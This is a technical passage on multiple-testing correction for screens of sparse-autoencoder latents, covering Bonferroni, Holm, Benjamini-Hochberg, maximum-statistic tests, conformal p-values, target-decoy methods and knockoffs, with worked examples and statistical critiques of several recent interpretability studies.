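After computing a valid p-value for each of the 16,384 latents, the researcher needs to choose a cutoff. The usual 0.05 produces hundreds of false positives, and how much stricter the cutoff should be depends on how the findings will be used.

### One named feature or a list of candidates

Suppose a study runs $m$ tests and rejects $R$ null hypotheses, of which $V$ are in fact true. The researcher sees $R$ but not $V$. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of the findings that are false, and the two standard error rates are

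$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}], \qquad \mathrm{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}.$$

The maximum in the denominator sets the false discovery proportion (FDP) to zero when there are no findings. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the chance of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over repetitions of the study, so the FDP in any one study can be higher or lower. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, and the two are equal when every null is true, because every finding is then false and the FDP is 1 whenever there are any findings.

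A safety argument might claim that a model's deceptive answers depend on one latent, so monitoring that latent would catch them. If the finding about that latent is false, the argument fails, even if 95 per cent of the study's other findings are correct. A latent chosen from a large screen to support such an argument should therefore pass a test that controls the FWER. If the researcher named the latent before the study and tested nothing else, no correction is needed. A list of candidates for follow-up experiments can include some false leads. If 10 latents out of 100 are false leads, the researcher has wasted some work, but insisting on none would have made the list far shorter.

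An FDR guarantee covers the whole list, not subsets of it. Suppose a list of 100 latents contains five false discoveries, as we would expect at an FDR of 0.05. Eighty of the latents are in early layers and have obvious effects, so all five false discoveries are among the other 20. If a paper discusses only those 20, 25 per cent of the latents it discusses are false discoveries.

### Bonferroni and Holm

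The Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. If $m_0$ of the nulls are true, the chance of rejecting at least one of them is at most the sum of their separate chances of rejection, $m_0\alpha/m$, which is no more than $\alpha$. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another. In the running example, the cutoff at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 3 in a million.

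Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer nulls.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, then $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, so that $p_{(k)}$ faces $\alpha/(m-k+1)$.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff, and reject only the nulls before it.

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate. When it reaches the first true null, all $m_0$ true nulls are still untested, so the cutoff is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any true null has a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$. When most nulls are true, the procedure gains little over Bonferroni. After 200 rejections out of 16,384 hypotheses, its cutoff has risen by about 1 per cent.

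### The maximum-statistic test

Bonferroni treats 16,384 correlated tests as if they were 16,384 separate chances to go wrong. The maximum-statistic test uses the correlations in the data instead. For the running example, with sign flips as the source of randomness, it works like this:

1. Put the ablation effects in a table with 500 rows for the prompts and 16,384 columns for the latents, and compute $|t_j|$ for every latent.
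2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, reverse the signs in that prompt's entire row.
3. Recompute all 16,384 statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times. The corrected p-value of latent $j$ is
$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |t_j|\}}{B+1},$$
where $M_b$ is the maximum from repetition $b$.

A study makes at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the true nulls passes the cutoff, so the researcher needs the distribution of that largest statistic to set the cutoff. Flipping the signs of whole rows preserves the correlations between latents. If the 16,384 latents formed 1,024 groups of 16, with identical effects within each group, the cutoff for $|t|$ would fall from about 4.7 under Bonferroni to about 4.1.

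The p-values from step 4 already include the correction, so a few hundred repetitions are enough at the 0.05 level, and the test avoids the resolution limit of separate permutation tests. Like the sign-flip test, it assumes symmetry, but the assumption must hold for all latents jointly. The statistics must also be on a common scale, because with raw effects instead of $t$ statistics, the latents with the most variable effects would set the cutoff for all the others.

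Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a maximum-statistic test to look for latents that distinguish two kinds of answer from a small Qwen model. One pool held 1,633 answers to introspective questions, all containing words such as "consciousness" or "reality", and the other held 1,994 answers on topics such as recipes and car repair. For each of about 32,000 latents, they computed the difference in mean activation between the pools, then repeated this after randomly reshuffling the answers between pools 200 times. The largest difference between the original pools was 31.55. The largest difference from each reshuffle averaged 1.43, with 95 per cent of these values between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201.

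The same reshuffled maxima apply to every latent. The latent that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked first by a different score had a difference of 11.87, also far outside the null range. But the null hypothesis was never very plausible, because they had sorted the introspective answers by the words in them. They also reshuffled individual answers, although up to 100 came from the same prompt. Reshuffling whole prompts would have been a stricter test. The test concerns activations, so it can't show that any latent affects the answers. They relied on steering to show that.

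### Benjamini-Hochberg and why it works

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR.

1. Sort the p-values.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$.
3. Reject the nulls with the $k$ smallest p-values, including any that were above their own cutoff.

The proof for independent tests is short. Take one true null $i$ and imagine setting its p-value to zero. Let $R_i$ be the number of nulls BH would then reject, which depends only on the other p-values. BH rejects null $i$ exactly when $p_i \le \alpha R_i/m$, and whenever it does, the actual number of rejections $R$ equals $R_i$. Since $p_i$ is uniform and independent of $R_i$, the average contribution of null $i$ to the FDP is

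$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_i \le \alpha R_i/m\}}{R_i}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha R_i/m}{R_i}\right] = \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

Adding this up over the $m_0$ true nulls gives an FDR of $m_0\alpha/m$, which is at most $\alpha$.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) runs BH with $\alpha$ divided by $c(m) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, and it controls the FDR under any dependence among the p-values. If the p-value $p_i$ of a true null lies between $(k-1)\alpha/m$ and $k\alpha/m$, which happens with probability $\alpha/m$, BH can reject that null only if it makes at least $k$ rejections in total. The null therefore adds at most $1/k$ to the FDP. Summing over $k$ shows that each true null adds at most $c(m)\,\alpha/m$ to the FDR under BH. Dividing $\alpha$ by $c(m)$ reduces this to $\alpha/m$, so the total over all true nulls is at most $\alpha$.

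### Ten p-values

Here are ten p-values, with the cutoffs at level 0.05. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.005 throughout.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cutoff | BH cutoff | BY cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
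| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, six results pass. Bonferroni and Holm each accept two, and BY accepts one. BH accepts five, and the sixth p-value exceeds its cutoff by 0.001. The third p-value, 0.016, is also above its cutoff of 0.015, but BH still accepts that result because the fifth p-value is below its own cutoff and BH accepts all results with smaller p-values too.

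The procedures differ much more in a large screen. In the earlier example, 200 of the 16,384 latents have real effects, each with an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 0.05 threshold. If the tests are independent, the expected results are roughly as follows.

| Procedure | Cutoff for p | Real effects found, of 200 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 | 0.05 | 160 | 809 |
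| BH, FDR 0.1 | 0.00027 | 40 | 4 |
| BY, FDR 0.1 | 0.000004 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni, FWER 0.05 | 0.000003 | 6 | 0.05 |

### Dependence among latents

The tests in an ablation screen use the same prompts, and a prompt on which the model gives two answers similar probabilities can produce large effects for many latents at once. Latents also overlap in direction. If $d_j$ and $d_k$ have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting $a_j d_j$ also subtracts half that amount along $d_k$, so later layers receive partly the same edit. A wide dictionary often splits one concept among several latents, which fire on similar text and have similar effects.

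BH remains valid under one kind of dependence, positive regression dependence on the true nulls. Roughly, it requires that when the p-value of a true null is larger, the other p-values don't tend to be smaller. Formally, for each true null $i$ and each increasing set $D$ (a set that, with any point, also contains every point with equal or larger coordinates),

$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_m) \in D \mid p_i = x\big) \text{ does not decrease as } x \text{ grows.}$$

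The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure provably controls the false discovery rate when the test statistics have positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS). One-sided tests on normal statistics with no negative correlations satisfy this condition. Ablation screens usually can't be shown to satisfy it, because the tests are mostly two-sided and some latents push the same token in opposite directions. In simulations BH tends to stay close to its nominal level anyway, but no theorem guarantees this in general.

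A researcher who wants proven FDR control can switch to BY, which is stricter than BH. For 16,384 tests, $c(m)$ is about 10.3, so BY at an FDR of 0.1 is the same as BH at just under 0.01. In the table above, switching to BY loses 33 of the 40 real findings and leaves hardly more than Bonferroni would. At that point, the researcher might as well use a maximum-statistic test, which controls the FWER and gains power from the correlations.

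Even when BH keeps the FDR at its target level, the FDP in a particular study can be far from that level. Suppose a screen finds 180 real effects, along with 20 false positives on average. If the false positives are independent, their number will nearly always be between 12 and 29, and the FDP between 6 and 14 per cent. Now suppose irrelevant latents come in groups of 20 that pass or fail together. The average number of false positives is still 20, but the number in any one study is now 0, 20, 40 or more.

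| False groups that pass | Chance | FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 25% or more |

In the extreme case, all the irrelevant latents share a single p-value. BH at 0.1 then makes no false discoveries in nine studies out of ten, and in the tenth it declares every latent in the dictionary a discovery. The FDR is still below 0.1. Some procedures limit the probability that the FDP exceeds a stated value, which is a better guarantee for a researcher who will only run the study once.

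Splitting also affects how to interpret the FDR, which is calculated over latents rather than concepts. If one real concept is split across 50 latents, those 50 true discoveries allow about five false ones at an FDR of 0.1. About 90 per cent of the latents on the list are then true discoveries, but only one of the six concepts is real.

### Estimating how many nulls are true

With independent tests, the true FDR of BH is $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0 = m_0/m$ is the share of nulls that are true. If only half of them are, BH at 0.05 delivers 0.025. A researcher can estimate $\pi_0$ and use up the slack. True nulls have uniform p-values, so most p-values above one half should come from them, and a slightly cautious estimate is

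$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{j : p_j > 0.5\}}{0.5\,m}.$$

Two of the ten p-values above exceed 0.5, which gives $\hat\pi_0 = 3/5 = 0.6$. Running BH at $0.05/0.6 \approx 0.083$ raises the sixth cutoff to 0.05, so the sixth result passes.

Estimating $\pi_0$ gains little in an ablation screen. If 200 of 16,384 latents matter, $\pi_0$ is 0.99. If the researcher instead tests point nulls with so many prompts that nearly all of them are false, the estimate approaches zero and the procedure declares almost every latent significant. With a minimum-effect null, latents with effects well inside the margin have p-values close to 1, so $\hat\pi_0$ comes out above 1 and the researcher should run ordinary BH. Correlated tests also make the estimate noisy.

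### Testing by layer or by cluster

A study that covers every layer of a model can correct once for all its tests or separately within each layer. Separate corrections are fine for a claim about one layer that the researcher chose beforehand, but they don't control the FDR of the combined list. If 25 of 26 layers contain no relevant latents and the last one yields three real discoveries, BH at 0.05 has a 5 per cent chance of a false discovery in each of the 25, so on average about a quarter of the combined list would be false. Researchers can instead test whole layers first, then test latents only in the layers that pass, at a stricter level. If 10 of 26 layers pass, the level within them becomes $0.05 \times 10/26 \approx 0.019$. This keeps the average FDP across the selected layers at 0.05 if the first step meets suitable conditions.

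Researchers can also group latents that may split a concept between them. They cluster the latents by direction or by how often they fire together, ablate each cluster as a whole, and correct for the number of clusters. The clusters must be chosen without using the ablation effects. As with cluster-based thresholds in brain imaging, a discovery applies to the whole cluster and doesn't identify which latent is responsible.

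Testing features jointly can also reveal effects that testing them one at a time misses. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered their Qwen model away from three latents at once, 7 of 72 answers turned into templates full of meaningless codes. Steering five unrelated triples of latents equally hard produced no such templates in 360 answers. Steering away from one of the three original latents, with a similar disturbance to the activations, produced them in 1 of 90 answers, though the confidence intervals for one and three latents overlap slightly.

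In a nested design, a miss at an early level causes further misses at later levels. Bleher's method links groups of neurons that change together and applies a Bonferroni correction separately for each group size. A larger group can enter the structure only if all its subgroups are already in it. The correction removed only occasional links between two neurons, but each missing link also excluded every larger group containing it, so the number of larger groups dropped considerably.

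### Single-token latents in 208 layers

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 208 tests, one per layer across seven model-dictionary combinations, and applied BH to all of them together. They studied latents tied to a single word because there is a clear prediction that ablating such a latent should lower that word's logit.

They chose latents whose direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other token's. On 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, they subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and averaged the change in that token's logit. As controls for each latent, they took five others from the same dictionary with mean activations within a factor of two of its own, and measured their effect on the same token's logit at the same positions. For each layer, they then used a one-sided rank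 test to check whether subtracting the single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits more than subtracting the controls did.

At an FDR of 0.05, BH rejects the null hypothesis in 178 of the 208 layers. Because the BH cutoff rises with the number of rejections, it is $178 \times 0.05/208 \approx 0.043$ here, only slightly stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. One layer of Gemma 2 2B passes with a p-value of 0.040 and another fails with 0.047. Bonferroni's cutoff would be 0.00024. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, all 26 layers pass BH, but only 14 would pass Bonferroni. On average, up to nine of the 178 rejections could be false discoveries, which matters little for the overall pattern but a good deal for conclusions about a particular layer.

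The controls provided a weak test, since their median effect on the word's logit was about 0.001 at most. Perhaps a latent that fires strongly elsewhere does very little at the positions where the word's own latent is active. Cho and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, using the remaining latents that pointed in the most similar direction as controls, to check that the result didn't come from selecting latents that point towards the word's embedding. Eight of nine layers still passed. The match was rough, though, because few other latents point so closely at a single word. In one Llama layer, the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-token latents, so geometry alone may explain a large part of the effect there.

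Each of these tests compares two groups of latents, so its p-value supports a claim about the group as a whole. In a hypothetical layer with 100 single-token latents and 500 controls, suppose 30 of the 100 clearly lower their word's logit and the other 70 behave just like controls. The rank test would give a p-value of about one in a million, even though 70 per cent of the single-token latents have no special effect. Something similar seems to happen in the real data. Pooled over all six models, only 13 per cent of latents for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of latents for numbers.

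A rank test also ignores how large the effects are. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries where all 26 layers passed, the median single-token latent lowered its word's logit by 0.0024, which cuts the word's odds by about 0.24%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median reduction was 0.37. Identifying which latents matter would require a p-value for each latent across passages, preferably from a test of whether its effect exceeds a minimum size, and a multiple-testing correction over thousands of latents instead of 208 layers.

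### Corrections for labels and for sets of heads

Two other studies from 2026 correct for multiple tests, but they too apply the correction to something other than the effects of single features.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of signals, the narrow parts of one component's output that make a later attention head attend to a given token. A language model described each signal, and a second model judged whether the description fitted each of 20 text examples where the signal was strong and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to get a p-value for the difference in acceptance, and controlled the FDR at 5 per cent within each layer. By this standard, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B were interpretable.

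The median scores may explain why Gemma did worst. In GPT-2, they correspond to a description that fits about 17 of the 20 strong examples and 8 of the 20 random ones (p = 0.004). In Gemma, the counts are about 16 and 12 (p = 0.15). With only 40 judgements per signal, a description has to be quite specific to pass. The model that wrote the description had also already seen the 20 strong examples, and an FDR correction doesn't remove that advantage.

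*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether a small set of attention heads governs sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statement. Three interventions on six models gave 18 tests, and 14 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure at 0.05. Two interventions act on the whole set of heads and one removes a direction from the residual stream, so a passing test doesn't show that any individual head affects sycophancy.

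Pandey attributes the four failures to baseline rates and redundancy. Qwen3-8B agreed with the user every time, so its rate could not rise, and the 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1 per cent of the total, so other heads may compensate. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results and don't all fit them. Qwen's rate could still have fallen, and it did fall by 61 points when Pandey set the same heads to zero instead of their mean. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the user only 3.5 per cent of the time, so its rate had plenty of room to rise, and removing the direction did raise it by 27 points.

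### What passing or failing means for one feature

An FDR of 0.1 is an average over the strong and marginal findings on a list, so the chance of being false varies from latent to latent. In the screen with 200 real effects, BH at 0.1 gives a list of about 44 latents, of which about 4 are false. A latent with a p-value of one in a million has less than a 1 per cent chance of being false, while a latent right at the cutoff, with a p-value of 0.00027, has about a 23 per cent chance. Statisticians call the probability for a particular p-value the local false discovery rate. Estimating it requires a model of how many real effects there are and how large they are. A researcher who can't supply such a model should at least report the p-values along with the list.

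A latent that misses the cutoff may still matter, since the same screen misses 160 of the 200 latents that do. The cutoff also depends on which other tests are in the study. If we drop the tenth of the ten p-values, 0.88, the sixth BH cutoff rises from 0.030 to 0.033, and the sixth result passes even though its data haven't changed.

Cho and colleagues' results show that a failed test may be weak evidence against an effect. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B failed with a p-value of 0.5, but only one of its latents qualified for the test, so it had almost no chance of passing. Results also differed between dictionaries for the same network. In Gemma 3 1B, 9 of 26 layers passed with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and 18 of 25 passed with a different family of dictionaries.

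To claim that a feature doesn't matter, a researcher can use the test for negligible effects described earlier, or show that the study would have found an effect if one existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the second approach when they compared circuits from common and rare tokens. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of them. Their procedure found the difference in all six.

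## Using control features to calibrate error: exchangeability and knockoffs

Bonferroni, BH and the other corrections require valid p-values, and if only one of 16,384 latents is a discovery, detecting it can require 163,839 random controls for that latent alone. Researchers need far fewer if all latents share one set of controls, or if each latent has a single control and they estimate the error rate from the whole list of latents. Both approaches require controls that behave like irrelevant latents, but not a formula for how irrelevant effects are distributed.

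### Exchangeability

Let $T$ be the size of a latent's average ablation effect, and let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the sizes for $n$ controls. These $n+1$ values are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This condition has to hold only when the latent is irrelevant. In that case $T$ is equally likely to have any rank, so with 99 controls an irrelevant latent has the largest effect 1 time in 100. The effects do not need to be normally distributed.

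Exchangeability fails if the controls are systematically weaker than the latent. Suppose a random direction carries a quarter of the variance of the latent it stands in for. Ablating it then makes an edit half as long, so its effects are roughly half as large. Suppose also that the average effects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for irrelevant latents and 0.002 for controls.

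| Share of controls above the cutoff | Cutoff | Share of irrelevant latents above it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0039 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.0052 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.0066 | 10% |

At the strictest cutoff, about 1,640 of 16,384 irrelevant latents would pass instead of 16. Drawing more controls would only locate the wrong cutoff more precisely. The relative error grows from about 7-fold to 100-fold towards the tail, and the cutoff for a large screen has to be in the tail. Matching the length of the edits token by token removes this particular mismatch.

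### One pool of controls for every latent

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a problem with the same structure. An analyst has a set of ordinary data points and wants to know which new points come from a different distribution. If the controls are the ordinary points and the latents are the new ones, the conformal p-value of latent $j$ is

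$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : C_i \ge T_j\}}{n+1}.$$

This is the earlier Monte Carlo formula, except that the same $n$ controls are now used for every latent. With 16,383 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16,384, and BH at 0.1 can declare as few as ten latents relevant. These controls require about as many runs as the screen. A pool of 163,839 would let BH declare a single latent relevant and take about 82 million runs in total, instead of 82 million for each latent.

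Sharing the pool makes the p-values dependent. If the pool contains few large effects by chance, every latent's p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues show that any two null p-values have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, which is tiny, but its effect accumulates over many tests. Fisher's combination test, which merges all the p-values into one test of whether any null is false, is invalid here. With three times as many tests as controls, its false-positive rate at the 5 per cent level is 20.5 per cent.

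BH remains valid because the shared pool of controls creates a kind of positive dependence that BH tolerates. The proof assumes that the null latents are independent of one another and of the controls. If a researcher treats the 500 prompts as fixed and draws conclusions only about them, using the same prompts in every test does not violate this assumption. But latents that split one concept between them are still not independent draws.

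The guarantee is also an average over all the pools a researcher might have drawn. With 499 controls, an irrelevant latent beats the whole pool 1 time in 500 on average, but for about 14 per cent of pools the true rate is more than twice that. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values until they are valid for, say, 90 per cent of pools. With 1,000 controls, this raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

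### Counting controls above a cutoff

Researchers can also estimate the number of false discoveries directly, without p-values. Analysts in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, have done this for nearly two decades. A mass spectrometer records spectra from peptides (short pieces of protein), and software matches each spectrum to the best-fitting peptide in a database. Some matches are wrong, so analysts add decoys, which are real peptide sequences with their letters shuffled or reversed. Every decoy match is an error, so analysts can use the number of decoy matches above a given score to estimate how many wrong matches to real peptides also lie above it.

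*A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* describes the plainest version, which divides the decoys above the cutoff by the real matches above it. For an ablation screen with as many controls as latents, the estimate at cutoff $c$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(c) = \frac{\#\{i : C_i \ge c\}}{\#\{j : T_j \ge c\}}.$$

If 240 latents and 18 controls have effects above 0.02, about 18 of the 240 latents (7.5 per cent) are probably false discoveries.

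The same arithmetic applies to the matched controls in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, although the paper doesn't do it. Ablation supported about 180 of 405 labels. The controls passed 0.5 per cent of the time, so about two of the 405 would have passed anyway, and the estimated share of false discoveries is about 1 per cent. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the controls match the latents.

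Most proteomics software uses a paired version, called target-decoy competition. Each real peptide competes with its own decoy, and the analyst reports the real peptides that win and score above the cutoff. The number of decoys that win and score above the cutoff, plus one, estimates the number of false discoveries. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (Emery, Hasam et al., 2019) states that this controls the FDR if a wrong match is equally likely to go to the real peptide or the decoy, independently of the other matches.

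Pairing requires a weaker assumption than pooling because each control needs to be exchangeable only with its own latent. A latent that fires constantly, for example, can be paired with a control that also fires constantly. Emery and colleagues warn that pooling decoys across hypotheses can harm both power and FDR control. Their method, which gives each peptide several decoys, found up to 50 per cent more peptides than single-decoy methods at small FDR thresholds.

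Decoy-based software can still get its error rate wrong. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested such software by adding peptides to the search database that could not be in the sample, such as peptides from another species, without labeling them as such. None of three popular tools for one common type of data consistently controlled the FDR for peptides, and the results for whole proteins were much worse.

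Interpretability researchers could test pipelines like this, by hiding matched random directions among the latents. Suppose they plant as many directions as there are latents, and the pipeline selects 195 latents and 5 planted directions. The planted directions make up 2.5 per cent of the list, but the pipeline has probably selected about as many irrelevant latents too, so the estimated share of false selections should be 5 per cent. Wen and colleagues found that several published evaluations had left out this doubling and presented a lower bound as evidence that the software worked.

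### Efron's empirical null

If most latents are irrelevant, the latents themselves can serve as controls. Dividing each latent's average effect by its standard error gives a z-value. In theory, the z-values of irrelevant latents follow a standard normal distribution. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, shows that z-values from real data can depart from this distribution, as they clearly do in a comparison of test results at 3,748 California high schools. His solution, the empirical null, is to fit a normal curve to the central bulk of the z-values and use it as the null distribution.

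The fitted curve gives an estimate of the local false discovery rate,

$$\mathrm{fdr}(z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)},$$

where $f$ is the density of all the z-values, $f_0$ is the density under the null, and $p_0$ is the share of nulls that are true. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, 17 had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where Efron expected 2.68 from irrelevant genes. About 16 per cent of the 17 are therefore probably false discoveries. The standard normal fitted well in that study, but the calculation is the same for a fitted curve.

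The choice of curve matters a lot in an ablation screen, where unimportant latents have small effects rather than none. Suppose their true average effects have a standard deviation of 0.005. With the running example's standard error of 0.0045, their z-values have a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 1.

| | Standard normal | Empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant latents expected beyond ±3, of 16,384 | 44 | 745 |
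| p-value of a latent with z = 4 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |

With 50,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the z-values would be about 11. Most of the unimportant latents would be significant against a standard normal, but the empirical null widens to match the spread of the z-values. Testing against it therefore checks whether a latent's effect stands out from those of the other latents, much like a minimum-effect test with a margin estimated from the data.

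This works only if most latents are unimportant. Efron assumes that at least 90 per cent of the null hypotheses are true. If 40 per cent of the latents in a layer mattered, their effects would widen the fitted curve and many of them would go undetected. The method also assumes that the unimportant effects are normally distributed. If they have heavy tails, a curve fitted to the centre underestimates how often large ones occur, and the largest will look like discoveries.

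### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs are synthetic decoys for variables that are correlated with one another. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced them for linear regression. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced Model-X knockoffs, which extend the method to any relationship between the variables and the outcome.

Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ be the activations of $p$ latents on a piece of text, and let $Y$ be an outcome such as a label. Latent $j$ is null if $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given the other latents, so that $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$. The knockoffs $\tilde X = (\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p)$ must meet two conditions.

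- The swap property. Exchanging any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. With two latents, swapping the first gives
$$(X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde X_1, X_2, X_1, \tilde X_2).$$
- No extra information. Given $X$, the knockoffs are independent of $Y$. Building them without looking at $Y$ guarantees this.

Shuffling each latent's activations between texts would not produce valid knockoffs. Suppose $X_1$ is null but has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_2$, which does matter. A shuffled copy of $X_1$ has no correlation with $X_2$, so the real $X_1$ would predict $Y$ better than its copy and look relevant. The swap property requires the knockoff $\tilde X_1$ to also have a correlation of 0.8 with $X_2$.

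The rest of the procedure turns the comparison into an error rate.

1. Regress $Y$ on all $2p$ variables, with a penalty that shrinks many coefficients to zero. Let $\beta_j$ be the coefficient of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff.
2. Compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. A large positive value is evidence that the latent matters. Swapping latent $j$ with its knockoff reverses the sign of $W_j$ and leaves every other $W$ alone.
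3. If latent $j$ is null, that swap does not change the joint distribution of $X$, $\tilde X$ and $Y$, so $W_j$ is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2. The argument also covers any set of null latents swapped together. Given their sizes, the signs of the null $W$s therefore behave like independent tosses of a fair coin.
4. For any cutoff $t$, about as many nulls lie at or below $-t$ as at or above $t$. The count on the negative side estimates the false discoveries on the positive side, and if anything overestimates them, because some relevant latents can land there too.

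Let $N^-(t)$ be the number of latents with $W_j \le -t$, and $N^+(t)$ the number with $W_j \ge t$. The knockoff+ threshold $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ at which the estimated share of false discoveries is no more than the target $q$:

$$\frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q.$$

Selecting every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$ keeps the FDR at or below $q$ for any sample size if the researcher knows the distribution of $X$. As Emery and colleagues point out, this is the same competition as with decoys. The method needs no p-values, so it avoids the resolution limit, but at $q = 0.1$ it selects either no latents or at least ten.

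### A knockoff study of sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied Model-X knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance requires more sentences than latents. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 latents.

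At most 11 latents can have $W_j \le -0.158$, because the threshold requires $(1 + N)/129 \le 0.1$, where $N$ is the number of such latents.

Controlling the FDR at 10 per cent limits only the average share of false discoveries, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The share in this study could be higher. Suppose 20 of the 129 are false, which is 16 per cent, and 11 other nulls lie beyond the threshold on the negative side. Each of these 31 nulls was equally likely to fall on either side, and 11 or fewer would fall on the negative side about 7 per cent of the time. The knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar reports results for a single random seed, so another draw would probably produce a somewhat different list of discoveries.

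The procedure limits false discoveries, not misses, so its results do not establish the paper's further claim that the other 75 per cent of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar used a simple construction in which every latent has the same covariance gap from its knockoff. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many variables, because the knockoffs nearly duplicate the originals. The null hypothesis is also conditional on the other latents, so if two latents carry exactly the same information about sentiment, both count as null because neither adds anything to the other.

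The signs of the statistics give a rough upper limit on the number of nulls. Of the 512 values of $W$, 180 were zero or negative. If the coin-toss argument holds, at most about 360 of the latents (70 per cent) are null, and possibly far fewer, because weakly relevant latents can also have negative values.

Null latents should have negative statistics about half the time, and the threshold uses these values to estimate how many latents are selected by chance. The most negative statistics, down to −0.445, are therefore weak evidence for Enkhbayar's interpretation that those latents are "actively misleading" about sentiment. The paper's 5.4-fold gap in average $W$ between selected and rejected latents is also weak evidence of a real difference, because the procedure selected latents for having a large $W$. Selecting the top quarter of normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

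A more basic problem is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian model of $X$, although latent activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-largest $W$ was active on only 5.2 per cent of the inputs, with an average activation of 0.161. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance would be negative at least 40 per cent of the time. Exact zeros therefore distinguish the real latent from its knockoff, so the swap property fails.

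It is not known how much this matters. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) shows that the FDR rises in proportion to the errors in the assumed distribution of each variable given the others. Enkhbayar doesn't measure those errors. One could check this by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known set of latents, and counting how many of the selected latents are outside that set.

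Even with perfect knockoffs, the 129 latents would only be useful for predicting a human label, and the model might not use them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance, and Guo and colleagues list the study among those that do not test the effect of an intervention.

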